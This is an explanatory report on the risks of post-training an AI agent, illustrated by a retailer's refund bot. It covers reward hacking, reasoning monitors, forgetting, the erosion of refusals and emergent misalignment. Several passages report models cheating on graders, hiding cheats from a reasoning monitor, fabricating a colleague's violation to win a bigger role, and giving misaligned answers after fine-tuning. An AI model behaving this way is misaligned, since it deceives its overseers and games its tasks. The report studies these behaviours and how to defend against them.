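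Golechha and colleagues got less consistent results with OLMo and GPT-OSS models. In one test, the model could invent a violation by a human colleague to win a bigger role for itself. After learning to cheat, one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did so 65% of the time, but a second run with the same set-up did so only 39% of the time. When the hints were in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat but misbehaved little more than before. Inoculation had no measurable benefit in this study, but misbehaviour was too rare and the error bars too wide to conclude much from that, and commenters on their post agreed.

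A small custom run could therefore cause wider misbehaviour, but nobody can say how likely that is. Jose and Stastny's impossible tests are an extreme case because they rewarded only cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a milder effect that may be a better guide for the retailer. In its experiments, training GPT-OSS models on some cheats led them to use others they hadn't trained on, even when nobody asked them to cheat. Qwen models did this only when asked.

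### Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text can reveal a plan to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor with access to this reasoning could catch far more cheating than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be a weaker model than the one it watched. Developers might also want to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

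In a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, language associated with cheating fell by 61%, but solutions with signs of cheating rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

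If the 26% rise accurately reflects the increase in cheating, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell from 89 to 80. A monitor would still have had a clue in most cases, but it would have missed about four times as many cheats.

This was a small run, separate from any production model. In a similar Google run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model continued to mention cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google's policy is not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and a company running its own training should do the same. If a model grader scores the retailer's agent, the retailer should remove the reasoning from the transcript before passing it to the grader.

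### Which defences work?

#### Looking for leaks

A company can look for flaws in its environment before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model, when asked to repair a program, sometimes downloaded a newer version that already contained the fix. The developers then built a "hack agent" to search their environments for such shortcuts, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until it could find no more.

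Such a search can miss flaws that a stronger model later finds. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the training run, even though the environments had been audited beforehand. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, and others removed leaked information. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another kept the correct fix in the project's version history. The retailer could ask a strong model to earn the support reward without solving any problems. This test would probably expose early closing within an afternoon.

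#### A held-out grader

A held-out grader measures the real goal by a different method and is not used to update the model. In the keyword case, the separate measure of defects showed that the higher score did not reflect a real improvement. Cursor tests each new version of Composer on its own benchmarks before release, which could catch damage that the live reward misses.

The retailer could ask a random sample of customers whether the agent solved their problem. With 200 answers before training and 200 after, a fall from 67% to 55% would be about two and a half times the standard error, so the retailer would probably notice it. If the retailer then used the survey as a reward, it would need another independent check.

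When the held-out grader is a model, people need to check it on a wide range of cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

#### Reading the attempts

People can spot cheats that no grader was designed to catch if they read enough attempts. If a cheat occurs in 1% of attempts, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. A smaller sample may be enough if it is drawn from the highest-scoring attempts, which are more likely to include successful cheats.

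A model can help with the reading once people know what to look for. When Biddulph and Carroll gave two people and an AI judge the same written definitions of cheating and of admitting to it, the people agreed with each other on 93% of labels and with the judge on 88%. Neither figure measures the harder task of finding a cheat that nobody has described yet.

#### Several rewards and penalties

Adding rewards can remove the advantage of a known cheat. The retailer could treat a ticket as a failure if the same customer writes again about the same problem within a month. Under the current reward, closing tickets early scores 15 points more than careful work, and 45% of the customers whose tickets the agent closes early give up without complaining. With the new rule, careful work would score higher only if more than a third of these customers wrote again within the month.

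Cursor's extra rewards for Composer 2 are an example of this approach, but the company hasn't published a test with and without them. The evidence for penalties is better. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies on number puzzles where the model could cheat, and all of them reduced cheating to below 20% of attempts. Penalizing detected cheating and removing cheating examples from the SFT data before RL both preserved the model's real ability. Inoculation prompting reduced real performance early in training, and the model recovered only part of it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested penalties and inoculation on Qwen3-4B, and its best remedies performed about as well as training in an environment without the flaw that allowed cheating.

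Penalties work only if something can detect the cheating. The detector then becomes part of the reward, so the model may learn to evade it. The retailer should keep at least one detection method out of training, so that it can tell whether the penalty has stopped the cheating or just hidden it.

#### Stopping early and staying close to the original model

Stopping early helps when the model learns to do the job before it learns to cheat. In that case, real performance rises and then falls while the measured reward keeps climbing. Wahi cites earlier experiments with learned reward models that showed this pattern, but points out that a flawed reward doesn't always produce it. In the support example, the agent gets worse from the first update, so there is no good time to stop.

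The company also needs a held-out score to decide when to stop training, and it has to check that score often. Jose and Stastny's runs lasted only 24 updates. Nearly every model that had trained on the documents in favour of cheating was cheating after 10 to 15 updates, so testing every 20 updates would have been too late.

A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, is even less dependable. A cheat may require only a small change in behaviour, especially if the model already does it occasionally. Golechha and colleagues trained models without a KL penalty and with two strengths of it, and most of the models learned to cheat under most settings. With the stronger penalty, their 32-billion-parameter OLMo model more often wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did. In some attempts, it reasoned towards a genuine solution and then submitted a cheat.

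## How far does trained behaviour generalise, and what else does training change?

Even an accurate reward covers only the requests used in training, but the new weights affect how the model responds to every request. The refund agent could learn its practice cases well and still mishandle a new product line, lose the ability to reply in the format a colleague asks for, or stop refusing to help someone forge a receipt. A model can pass a test for one of these problems and fail the tests for the others.

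### Does the gain carry over to new cases?

A model can often reason more flexibly with a fact in its prompt than with the same fact learned through SFT. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, which it couldn't have learned in pre-training. In one test, the training sentences described fictional celebrities, for example as the director of a film. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, while others appeared in both orders. The model then had to choose the right name for descriptions of the name-first celebrities. After SFT its accuracy was near zero, because it always preferred names that had followed descriptions in other training sentences. With all the training sentences in its prompt instead, it got nearly every question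 right.

SFT had taught the model to continue from these names to their descriptions, but never from the descriptions to the names. When the sentences are in the prompt, the model can work out the reverse after it sees the question.

The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues also closed it by having a model rephrase, reverse and combine the training facts, then adding the results to the training data. After that, SFT often did better than the prompt. So if the retailer trains its agent on the rule that refunds over £200 need a manager's approval, the training data should include questions that start from the approval as well as from the amount.

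The prompt's advantage may not extend to other kinds of learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages with fixed grammars. Fine-tuning worked better on strings like those in the training data, and the methods did equally well on strings unlike those.

RL might generalise better than SFT because the model practises using what it knows. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested models trained in one of four domains on the other three. The trained models did better than the base model in nine of the twelve combinations of training and test domain. Training on mathematics improved results in every other domain, by as much as 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered the mathematics result by 4 points.

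Agents that act over many steps seem to transfer less well. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in all four. The table shows success rates for a version given some SFT before RL.

| RL training | Household tasks | Online shopping | Box-pushing puzzle | Science laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
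| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household tasks | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Online shopping | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Box-pushing puzzle | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Science laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Each run greatly improved performance on the task it trained on and worsened performance on all three others. Household training cut success on the laboratory tasks by almost half, even though the two sets of tasks require much the same actions.

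One likely cause is that the model learns a habit that suits only its training tasks. *Gym-V* (2026), which studied RL on visual tasks, found that the worst losses came from a "default strategy" that worked in training but was wrong elsewhere. A refund agent that has learned to begin every conversation by looking up an order might do so even when a customer only asks about opening hours.

Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, so that it had to pick out what mattered. After ordinary shopping training, average success in the other three environments fell from 18.0% to 13.3%. With the added details, it fell only to 17.7%, and the agent improved at shopping nearly as much as without them. After household training, however, the same technique recovered only about a sixth of the loss. Letting the agent reason step by step also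 helped preserve its performance in other environments. The retailer could easily try both techniques. It could add irrelevant details by filling its practice records with unrelated purchases and old notes.

### Why RL tends to forget less than SFT

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through new training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including coding and following instructions. Lighter training causes less forgetting simply because the model learns less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. RL left the old abilities nearly unchanged as the new one improved, while SFT models that reached similar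 scores on the new task lost much more of their old abilities.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to what the model already does because it learns from the model's own attempts. SFT instead pulls the model towards whatever the example answers look like.

Suppose that on one refund case the model approves the refund in wording A 60% of the time, approves it in wording B 20% of the time, and wrongly refuses 20% of the time. An ideal RL update would remove the refusals and keep the ratio between the two wordings, giving 75% A and 25% B. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is

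0.75 ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.2) = ln 1.25 = 0.22

If the retailer's example answers all use wording B, SFT moves the model towards 100% B, and the divergence is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. Both models always approve the refund, but the SFT model has moved seven times as far. If the clerks who wrote the examples had used a wording that the model produced only once in a thousand attempts before training, the divergence would be 6.9.

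Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges on the successful solution with the smallest KL divergence. Real runs don't follow this ideal exactly. Some of the mathematics models described earlier lost rare correct solutions, which the ideal update would have kept.

To test whether KL divergence predicts forgetting, the team used a small network that could recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

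Other experiments showed that SFT can cause as little forgetting as RL if its examples are close enough to the original model. In the digit task, SFT caused less forgetting than RL when it used the correct labels that required the smallest divergence from that model. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct attempts also worked about as well as GRPO. A company could therefore get much of RL's protection against forgetting from a simpler method, as long as it keeps sampling fresh attempts from the current model.

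#### Results that limit the claim

KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence explained about a quarter of the variation. Fast-Slow Training's lower drift therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its other abilities. Liu's agents forgot a good deal even though RL trained them on their own attempts.

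RL can also make a model forget tasks from the same training set. Once the model always solves a task, the updates come only from other tasks and can gradually undo what it has learned. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes tasks that a model repeatedly learns and forgets in this way. It also gives experimental evidence that replay (training again on earlier material) speeds up learning and keeps it stable. The retailer's agent may therefore fail a case at the end of the run that it mastered early on.

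Merging the weights of separately trained specialist models can also cause problems, because a change that helps one task can damage another. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on five tasks and merged the results in pairs. With one common merging method, the models trained with GRPO lost 7.1% of their performance on average, compared with 19% for those trained with SFT. However, the GRPO models lost 24% on logic puzzles.

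Part of Ren's explanation is that RL's updates shrink as the model improves. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, the average size of GRPO's advantage is

p · √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) · √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

This is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.44 at 95% and 0.20 at 99%. In the mathematics runs, the total change in the weights was about one-eighth as large with RL as with SFT.

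Ren and colleagues also found that learning from failed attempts reduced conflicts between tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found that it made little difference to forgetting. Both findings could be right. Merging adds two models' weight changes together, so the result depends directly on the size and direction of those changes, while an ordinary test of forgetting measures only one model's output.

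#### Following instructions

Training a model to reason can make it worse at following instructions. Tiwari and colleagues suspected this had happened to their fine-tuned mathematics model. A company could easily miss the problem because the model's score on the trained task may still rise, and would notice only when the agent ignored a new instruction in its system prompt.

The training method seems to matter here too. Instruction-following was one of the six abilities that Shenfeld and colleagues averaged, and that average barely fell with RL. Developers can also mix in replay data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adding examples from the base model's own instruction training and new examples written by the unmodified model. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of protection is selective. Training on the box puzzle lowered shopping success from 34.4% to 15.0% without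 earlier SFT on shopping, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. Skill at the box puzzle, which the SFT data didn't include, became more fragile.

### Do the developer's safeguards survive?

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a customer's further training can unintentionally weaken those refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can happen even when the training data looks harmless. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), as few as 100 examples are sometimes enough to do the full damage.

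In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used SFT on ordinary data to make 138 versions of eight chat models. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Those 84 included 81 of the 90 models trained on general instructions or coding, but only 3 of the 48 trained on school mathematics or medical questions.

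Narrow task data is still not reliably safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial damage after training on the same school mathematics problems, including in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had kept its refusals in Cao's experiments.

Models whose refusals had weakened could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the trained versions. At the end of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models. At the last position before the reply, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Training seems to have disrupted how the models turn recognition of harm into refusal. A company therefore can't check the safeguards just by asking the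 model whether a request is harmful.

#### RL on harmless tasks

RL may do less damage to safety than SFT. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen models before and after RL on mathematics or code. The rate of harmful replies fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across all the models and tests. It rose by about 25 points in two models that other teams had trained with SFT. The SFT models were trained on different material, though, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

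The average also hides increases in the models that started with more safeguards. On the largest test, the fall came from a mathematics model that already gave harmful replies to 62.6% of the requests. Harmful replies rose in all three runs that started from general chat models, from 14.3% to 14.9% and 17.1% in the two runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 9.9% to 15.7% in the run with the 32-billion-parameter model. The last increase is too large to attribute to chance.

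Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little change. In the ideal solution, RL multiplies the probability of each type of attempt by w = exp(g/β), before rescaling, where g is its success rate and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If s is the chance that an attempt is safe, then

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

When success is unrelated to safety, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. But this assumes that training finds the ideal solution separately for every request, including harmful ones that never appear in the training data. A real model uses the same weights for every request, so training on one can change its reply to another.

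Ordinary refusal tests can also miss damage to an agent that uses tools. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained models with RL to answer harmless questions by searching. The trained models' refusal scores stayed within a point of the original models', but under a stress test the safety of their search queries was up to about 70% lower. Changing the reward to penalise internal activity associated with harmful searches restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy. A company that trains an agent should therefore test the agent's tool use as well as its written answers.

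People can also use further training to remove safeguards deliberately, and *HarmRLVR* (2025) examines this risk for RL.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still become worse in other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw, with no warning about it. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as praising Nazi ideology or giving dangerous advice, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect. The team first reported the effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

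Training on insecure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention implied by the answers matters. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't show the same broad misbehaviour.

#### Competing explanations

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that training strengthens a character the model already learned from its pre-training text. The researchers found internal features linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation that became stronger during fine-tuning. Turning up single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. The researchers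 also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that the bad behaviour spreads to requests that resemble the training data. They measured how close each test question was to that data in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned models tended to give worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and a score for how evil the answer was. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misalignment by about half. Models given an evil system prompt instead of fine-tuning showed no such pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil character.

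*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards. These results fit Li's account but don't rule out Vetter's, because training could strengthen villain-like features while the request determines how strongly those features affect the answer.

Measured rates of misalignment depend on details of the test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but the effect largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rates change a lot with the judge and the scoring threshold, and that a general loss of ability can be mistaken for misalignment in the usual test.

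Most of this work used SFT on deliberately bad answers, so it doesn't show that an honest refund run would produce a misaligned model. The risk is greater if old transcripts contain misleading answers or the reward encourages cheating, which can also cause misbehaviour to spread. Examples from another model may also be risky, even if they look clean. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training on number sequences from a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

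Good behaviour can spread in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used RL to reward beneficial traits and found improvements in other domains as well.

### How does prompting compare?

A prompt can cause some of the same problems. A refund agent with twenty pages of instructions may handle other questions badly, and a paper cited in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned. But these effects end when the retailer removes the prompt or the paragraph that caused them.

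A company can undo a training run too, by going back to the old weights or removing the LoRA adapter. But this removes everything the model learned in the run, including the useful parts. Someone also has to notice the damage first, and it may affect requests nobody thought to test.

### What should a company test again after training?

The retailer should run the following tests on both the original and the trained model, with the same system prompt and tools:

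- **New refund cases.** These should include products, customer problems and policy changes that didn't appear in training.
- **Other work.** The agent should still answer ordinary customer questions and obey new instructions about format, length and when to ask for help.
- **Harmful requests.** Testers should read the tool calls as well as the replies, and include cases that arise in the middle of a task.
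- **Unrelated open questions.** The retailer should ask some of these normally and some in the format of a refund ticket, because Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when the format resembled the training data. It should score ability and coherence separately from misconduct.

Small samples can miss serious problems. If the agent complies with none of 30 harmful requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests could still be nearly 10%.

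The retailer should repeat the tests after every training run, even when it hasn't changed the data or the settings. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and data three times with different random seeds. The rate of compliance with harmful requests typically differed by 5 points across the three runs, and in one case by 26.

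## Where does the specification of behaviour live after training?

A behavioural specification is whatever states or determines how a model should behave, and training can leave parts of it in several places. The retailer's policy, for example, allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery. Before training, anyone at the company could find that rule in the system prompt. If the retailer trains the agent to apply the rule and then deletes it from the prompt, the agent may still refuse late requests, but nobody can point to the weights that make it do so.

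### One rule in five places

| Where the rule is | Who can read it | How to change it | How to check that it holds | When the limit becomes 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Anyone with access to the prompt | Edit a sentence | Test the agent | The next request carries the new limit |
| Example answers | Anyone, but they have to infer the limit | Correct the examples and retrain | Check the examples, then test the agent | The agent keeps the old limit until retraining |
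| Grader | Programmers, or anyone if it is a written rubric | Edit a line and retrain | Grade cases with known answers, then test the agent | The scores change at once, the agent only after retraining |
| Environment | Programmers | Edit the order system | Try to pay a late refund | The system blocks late payments, but the agent may still promise them |
| Weights | Nobody, in practice | Retrain, or contradict them in the prompt | Test the agent | The old limit stays |

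Example answers may never mention the refund limit. If the latest approved refund among them came on day 26 and the earliest refusal on day 41, any limit from 26 to 40 days fits the examples.

The environment differs from the other four because it can block a wrong action. The retailer could make the payment tool reject any refund after day 30, and the agent would learn from failed payments that late refunds don't work. If the live order system has the same check, it also stops a late refund whatever the agent decides, whereas a prompt, a set of examples or a grader can only make the right decision more likely.

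Cutting the limit from 30 days to 14 affects only requests made 15 to 30 days after delivery. If those are a tenth of the retailer's test cases, an agent that still applies the old limit could score 90%, so the retailer has to report these cases separately.

### From an instruction to a test

A system prompt is an instruction addressed to the model. The sentence "refunds only within 30 days" is part of the input, so the model can combine it with the rest of the input and with what it learned in training. It can then apply the rule to a case the prompt doesn't mention, such as an order that arrived in two parcels a week apart.

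RL can use the same rule without ever giving it to the model. Suppose the retailer puts it only in the grader:

reward = 1 if the decision matches (days since delivery ≤ 30), otherwise 0

This program runs only after the agent has finished, and the agent never sees the rule. OpenAI's Copernicus example has the same structure.

The rule affects the scores only through the cases in the training set. Two rules that give the same answers on all of those cases earn the same rewards, so the rewards do not favour the one the retailer meant. If every late request in the training set came from an angry customer, an agent that refused angry customers and approved calm ones could earn the full reward. A nearly correct rule can also earn nearly the full reward. If requests are spread evenly over 60 days, an agent that applies a limit of 32 days is wrong only on days 31 and 32 and earns about 97% of the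 reward.

After training, the retailer can still read the grader, but it only shows how the agent's answers were scored. Training used those scores to update the weights, which may now encode the 30-day rule, a rule close to it, or a habit that gave the right answers during training.

The retailer can find out which only by testing, and tests cover only what somebody thought to try. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) has AI agents build customer-service agents. In one run, the resulting agent passed all ten of its builder's tests but failed two-fifths of the benchmark's own tests, on parts of the policy that the builder's tests didn't cover. The builder wrote code rather than training weights, so this danger isn't unique to training, but a colleague could have read the untested parts of that code. For a rule in the weights, the retailer should at least test both sides of the limit, with calm and angry customers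 and several kinds of product.

#### Are prompts any better?

One objection is that models don't reliably obey prompts either. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a banking benchmark on which the best published results reach only about 40%, even with the necessary policy documents in the system prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reviews research in which models drifted from their instructions over long conversations or followed low-priority instructions more reliably than high-priority ones.

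A model can follow rules much better after training on them than when they are only in its prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, generated artificial company policies with nested conditions. With one of the harder policies in its prompt, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 1% of tasks. After further training on the policy, it succeeded on 85% with only a short identifier replacing the policy text in the prompt.

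A readable rule is therefore not necessarily an effective one, and a company that cares only about today's success rate might reasonably prefer to train the behaviour into the weights. But a written rule makes errors easier to identify. If a prompted agent approves a refund on day 33, anyone can see that it broke a rule in its input, whereas a trained agent that does the same may be correctly applying the rule it learned.

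The other objection is that a grader can be more exact than prose. "Within 30 days" doesn't settle whether the count starts at the order or the delivery, or whether day 30 is allowed. A programmer who writes this condition into a grader has to decide both. That exactness is an advantage. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) reports that audits of a widely used customer-service benchmark found that slight ambiguities in a policy or a success criterion could change whether an agent passed.

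The grader applies the condition exactly, but the model learns only an approximation of it from training. The retailer can keep the exact condition by also running it in the live order system, and it can copy the clarified wording into the prompt.

A prompt contains only part of the specification. An instruction to allow refunds within 30 days works only because the weights already encode the meanings of "refund" and "within" and a tendency to follow instructions. Moving the rule into the weights removes the part of the specification that people can inspect and edit.

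### Methods that turn text into weights

Because a grader's score carries so little information, several methods use the text of a rule during training and remove it afterwards.

#### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave the same way without a prompt as it did with one. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), a "teacher" model with detailed instructions in its prompt answers many practice questions, so nobody has to write the answers by hand. The same model, as the "student", then learns to give those answers without the instructions. For the retailer, the teacher would have the refund policy in its prompt, and the student would have only the customer's message.

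Snell and colleagues distilled instructions into the weights of an 11-billion-parameter model and tested it on ten language tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers. Before distillation, the model scored 43.4 with instructions and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, keeping about three-quarters of the benefit. Leaving out the instructions also cut the number of tokens processed to about an eleventh.

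In this version, the student copies answers that it might never have written itself. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write the answers instead. The teacher reads each one with the prompt c in view, and training reduces the difference between the two models' predictions at every token:

loss = average over tokens of KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) )

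Here y_<t is the part of the student's answer written so far, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. On medical questions, an optimised system prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B from 68.4% to 72.2%. Without the prompt, the model reached 75.2% after the older kind of distillation and 76.7% after the new kind. Two other models also did better after distillation than with the prompt, both on these questions and on spotting harmful posts. The students had practised on questions from the same datasets, which may explain why they did better than the prompt they were learning from. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) found that, on a Wikipedia task, learning from the teacher's answers was faster but levelled off at a lower score than learning from the student's own.

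A company that keeps the original prompt as a precaution after distilling it into a student model may make the model less accurate. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, putting the prompt back lowered accuracy and overturned many answers that had been right without it. The training objective controls only what the student does without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. Adding a penalty for differences between the student's predictions with and without the prompt reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 cases, by 7.2 percentage points on average.

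#### Learning from written feedback

SDPO, which did so well on the adversarial rules task, applies the same idea to comments on individual attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B writes a function whose output includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the software runs the same model over that answer with the feedback in the prompt, the predictions change mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range, so training mainly changes the model's predictions at those tokens.

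Unlike GRPO, SDPO gives each possible token its own advantage:

advantage = log [ probability with the feedback / probability without it ]

Suppose the refund agent is answering a request made on day 41. Without feedback, it gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" a probability of 0.3. With the comment "the limit is 30 days", these become 0.1 and 0.85. The advantages are ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 for "approve" and ln(0.85/0.3) = +1.04 for "refuse". The greeting at the start of the reply is about equally likely with or without the comment, so its tokens get an advantage of roughly zero.

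SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on competitive programming problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per attempt, it still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even without the token-level detail. But the method depends on a model that can use the feedback, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

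Cursor used a similar method to train Composer 2.5. An attempt can include hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely changes the final reward. Cursor's software inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as "Reminder: Available tools…" followed by the list, which makes the wrong call less likely and a valid one more likely. For that turn only, Cursor trains the model to bring its predictions without the hint closer to those it makes with the hint, while ordinary RL continues over the whole attempt. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication, but didn't report in its announcement how much the hints contributed.

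*Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026) distils written rules in this way, but first measures how much each rule changes the model's predictions and uses the result to set how strongly and for how long to train. The retailer could make the same measurement. If adding the 30-day rule to the prompt barely changes the agent's decisions, distilling that prompt won't teach the agent much.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes distillation as a way to compile away the need for feedback. Compiled code, like a trained model, is hard to read, but programmers keep the source and can recompile it to get a program that does the same thing. By contrast, two training runs on the same text can produce models that behave differently. The retailer should still keep every policy, hint and comment it trained on, because these are the best record of what it was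 trying to teach.

#### Editing the weights directly

In weight-space programming, a strong language model reads another model's weights and edits them, without any training. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) uses this method to replace the prompt "Let's think step by step". Adding that phrase to grade-school mathematics problems raises Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 40.8% to 59.0%. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon sixteen worked solutions and access to the weights, but didn't mention the phrase. Over four runs, the edited models averaged 59.1% without the phrase, and adding it made no further difference. One of the edits changed only 3,069 weights. Putting sixteen worked solutions in the prompt still did better, at 67.4%.

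For simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite, the editing models often wrote a small unit with two parts, one that detects the format of the prompt and one that adds the effect of the task. This unit is the closest thing so far to a rule that people can read in the weights. Skianis and Likas tested the readable part of 47 edits on its own, and in 37 of them it kept at least 90% of the accuracy. In five others, a readable unit was present but different changes produced the behaviour, so anyone relying on that unit would have misunderstood the edit.

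These edits were also fragile. GPT-6 Astra's edit scored 92.6% with the prompt format the model had been given, but 12.8% when the same questions came in a question-and-answer format. Telling the model in advance that it would be scored on four formats raised the average across them from 32% to 78%. A second edit could also disable the first without changing any of its numbers. In one model, an edit for naming capital cities made every word look like the name of a country, and the accuracy of an earlier edit for opposites fell from 90.5% to zero.

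An ordinary RL run offers even less to read, because nobody designed the changes it makes to the model. Even a small change can be unreadable. The 13 numbers trained in the TinyLoRA experiment would fit on one line, but a reader couldn't find anything about mathematics in them.

### Written standards as training targets

A written standard can also stay in the grader during training, as a rubric for a grading model like the one for Copernicus's explanations. People who don't write code can read and correct a rubric, but it affects the agent only indirectly. The scores depend on how the grading model interprets a phrase such as "explains the refusal clearly", and the agent's weights come to reflect those scores. When the agent behaves oddly, the retailer should check the grading model's scores before rewriting the rubric.

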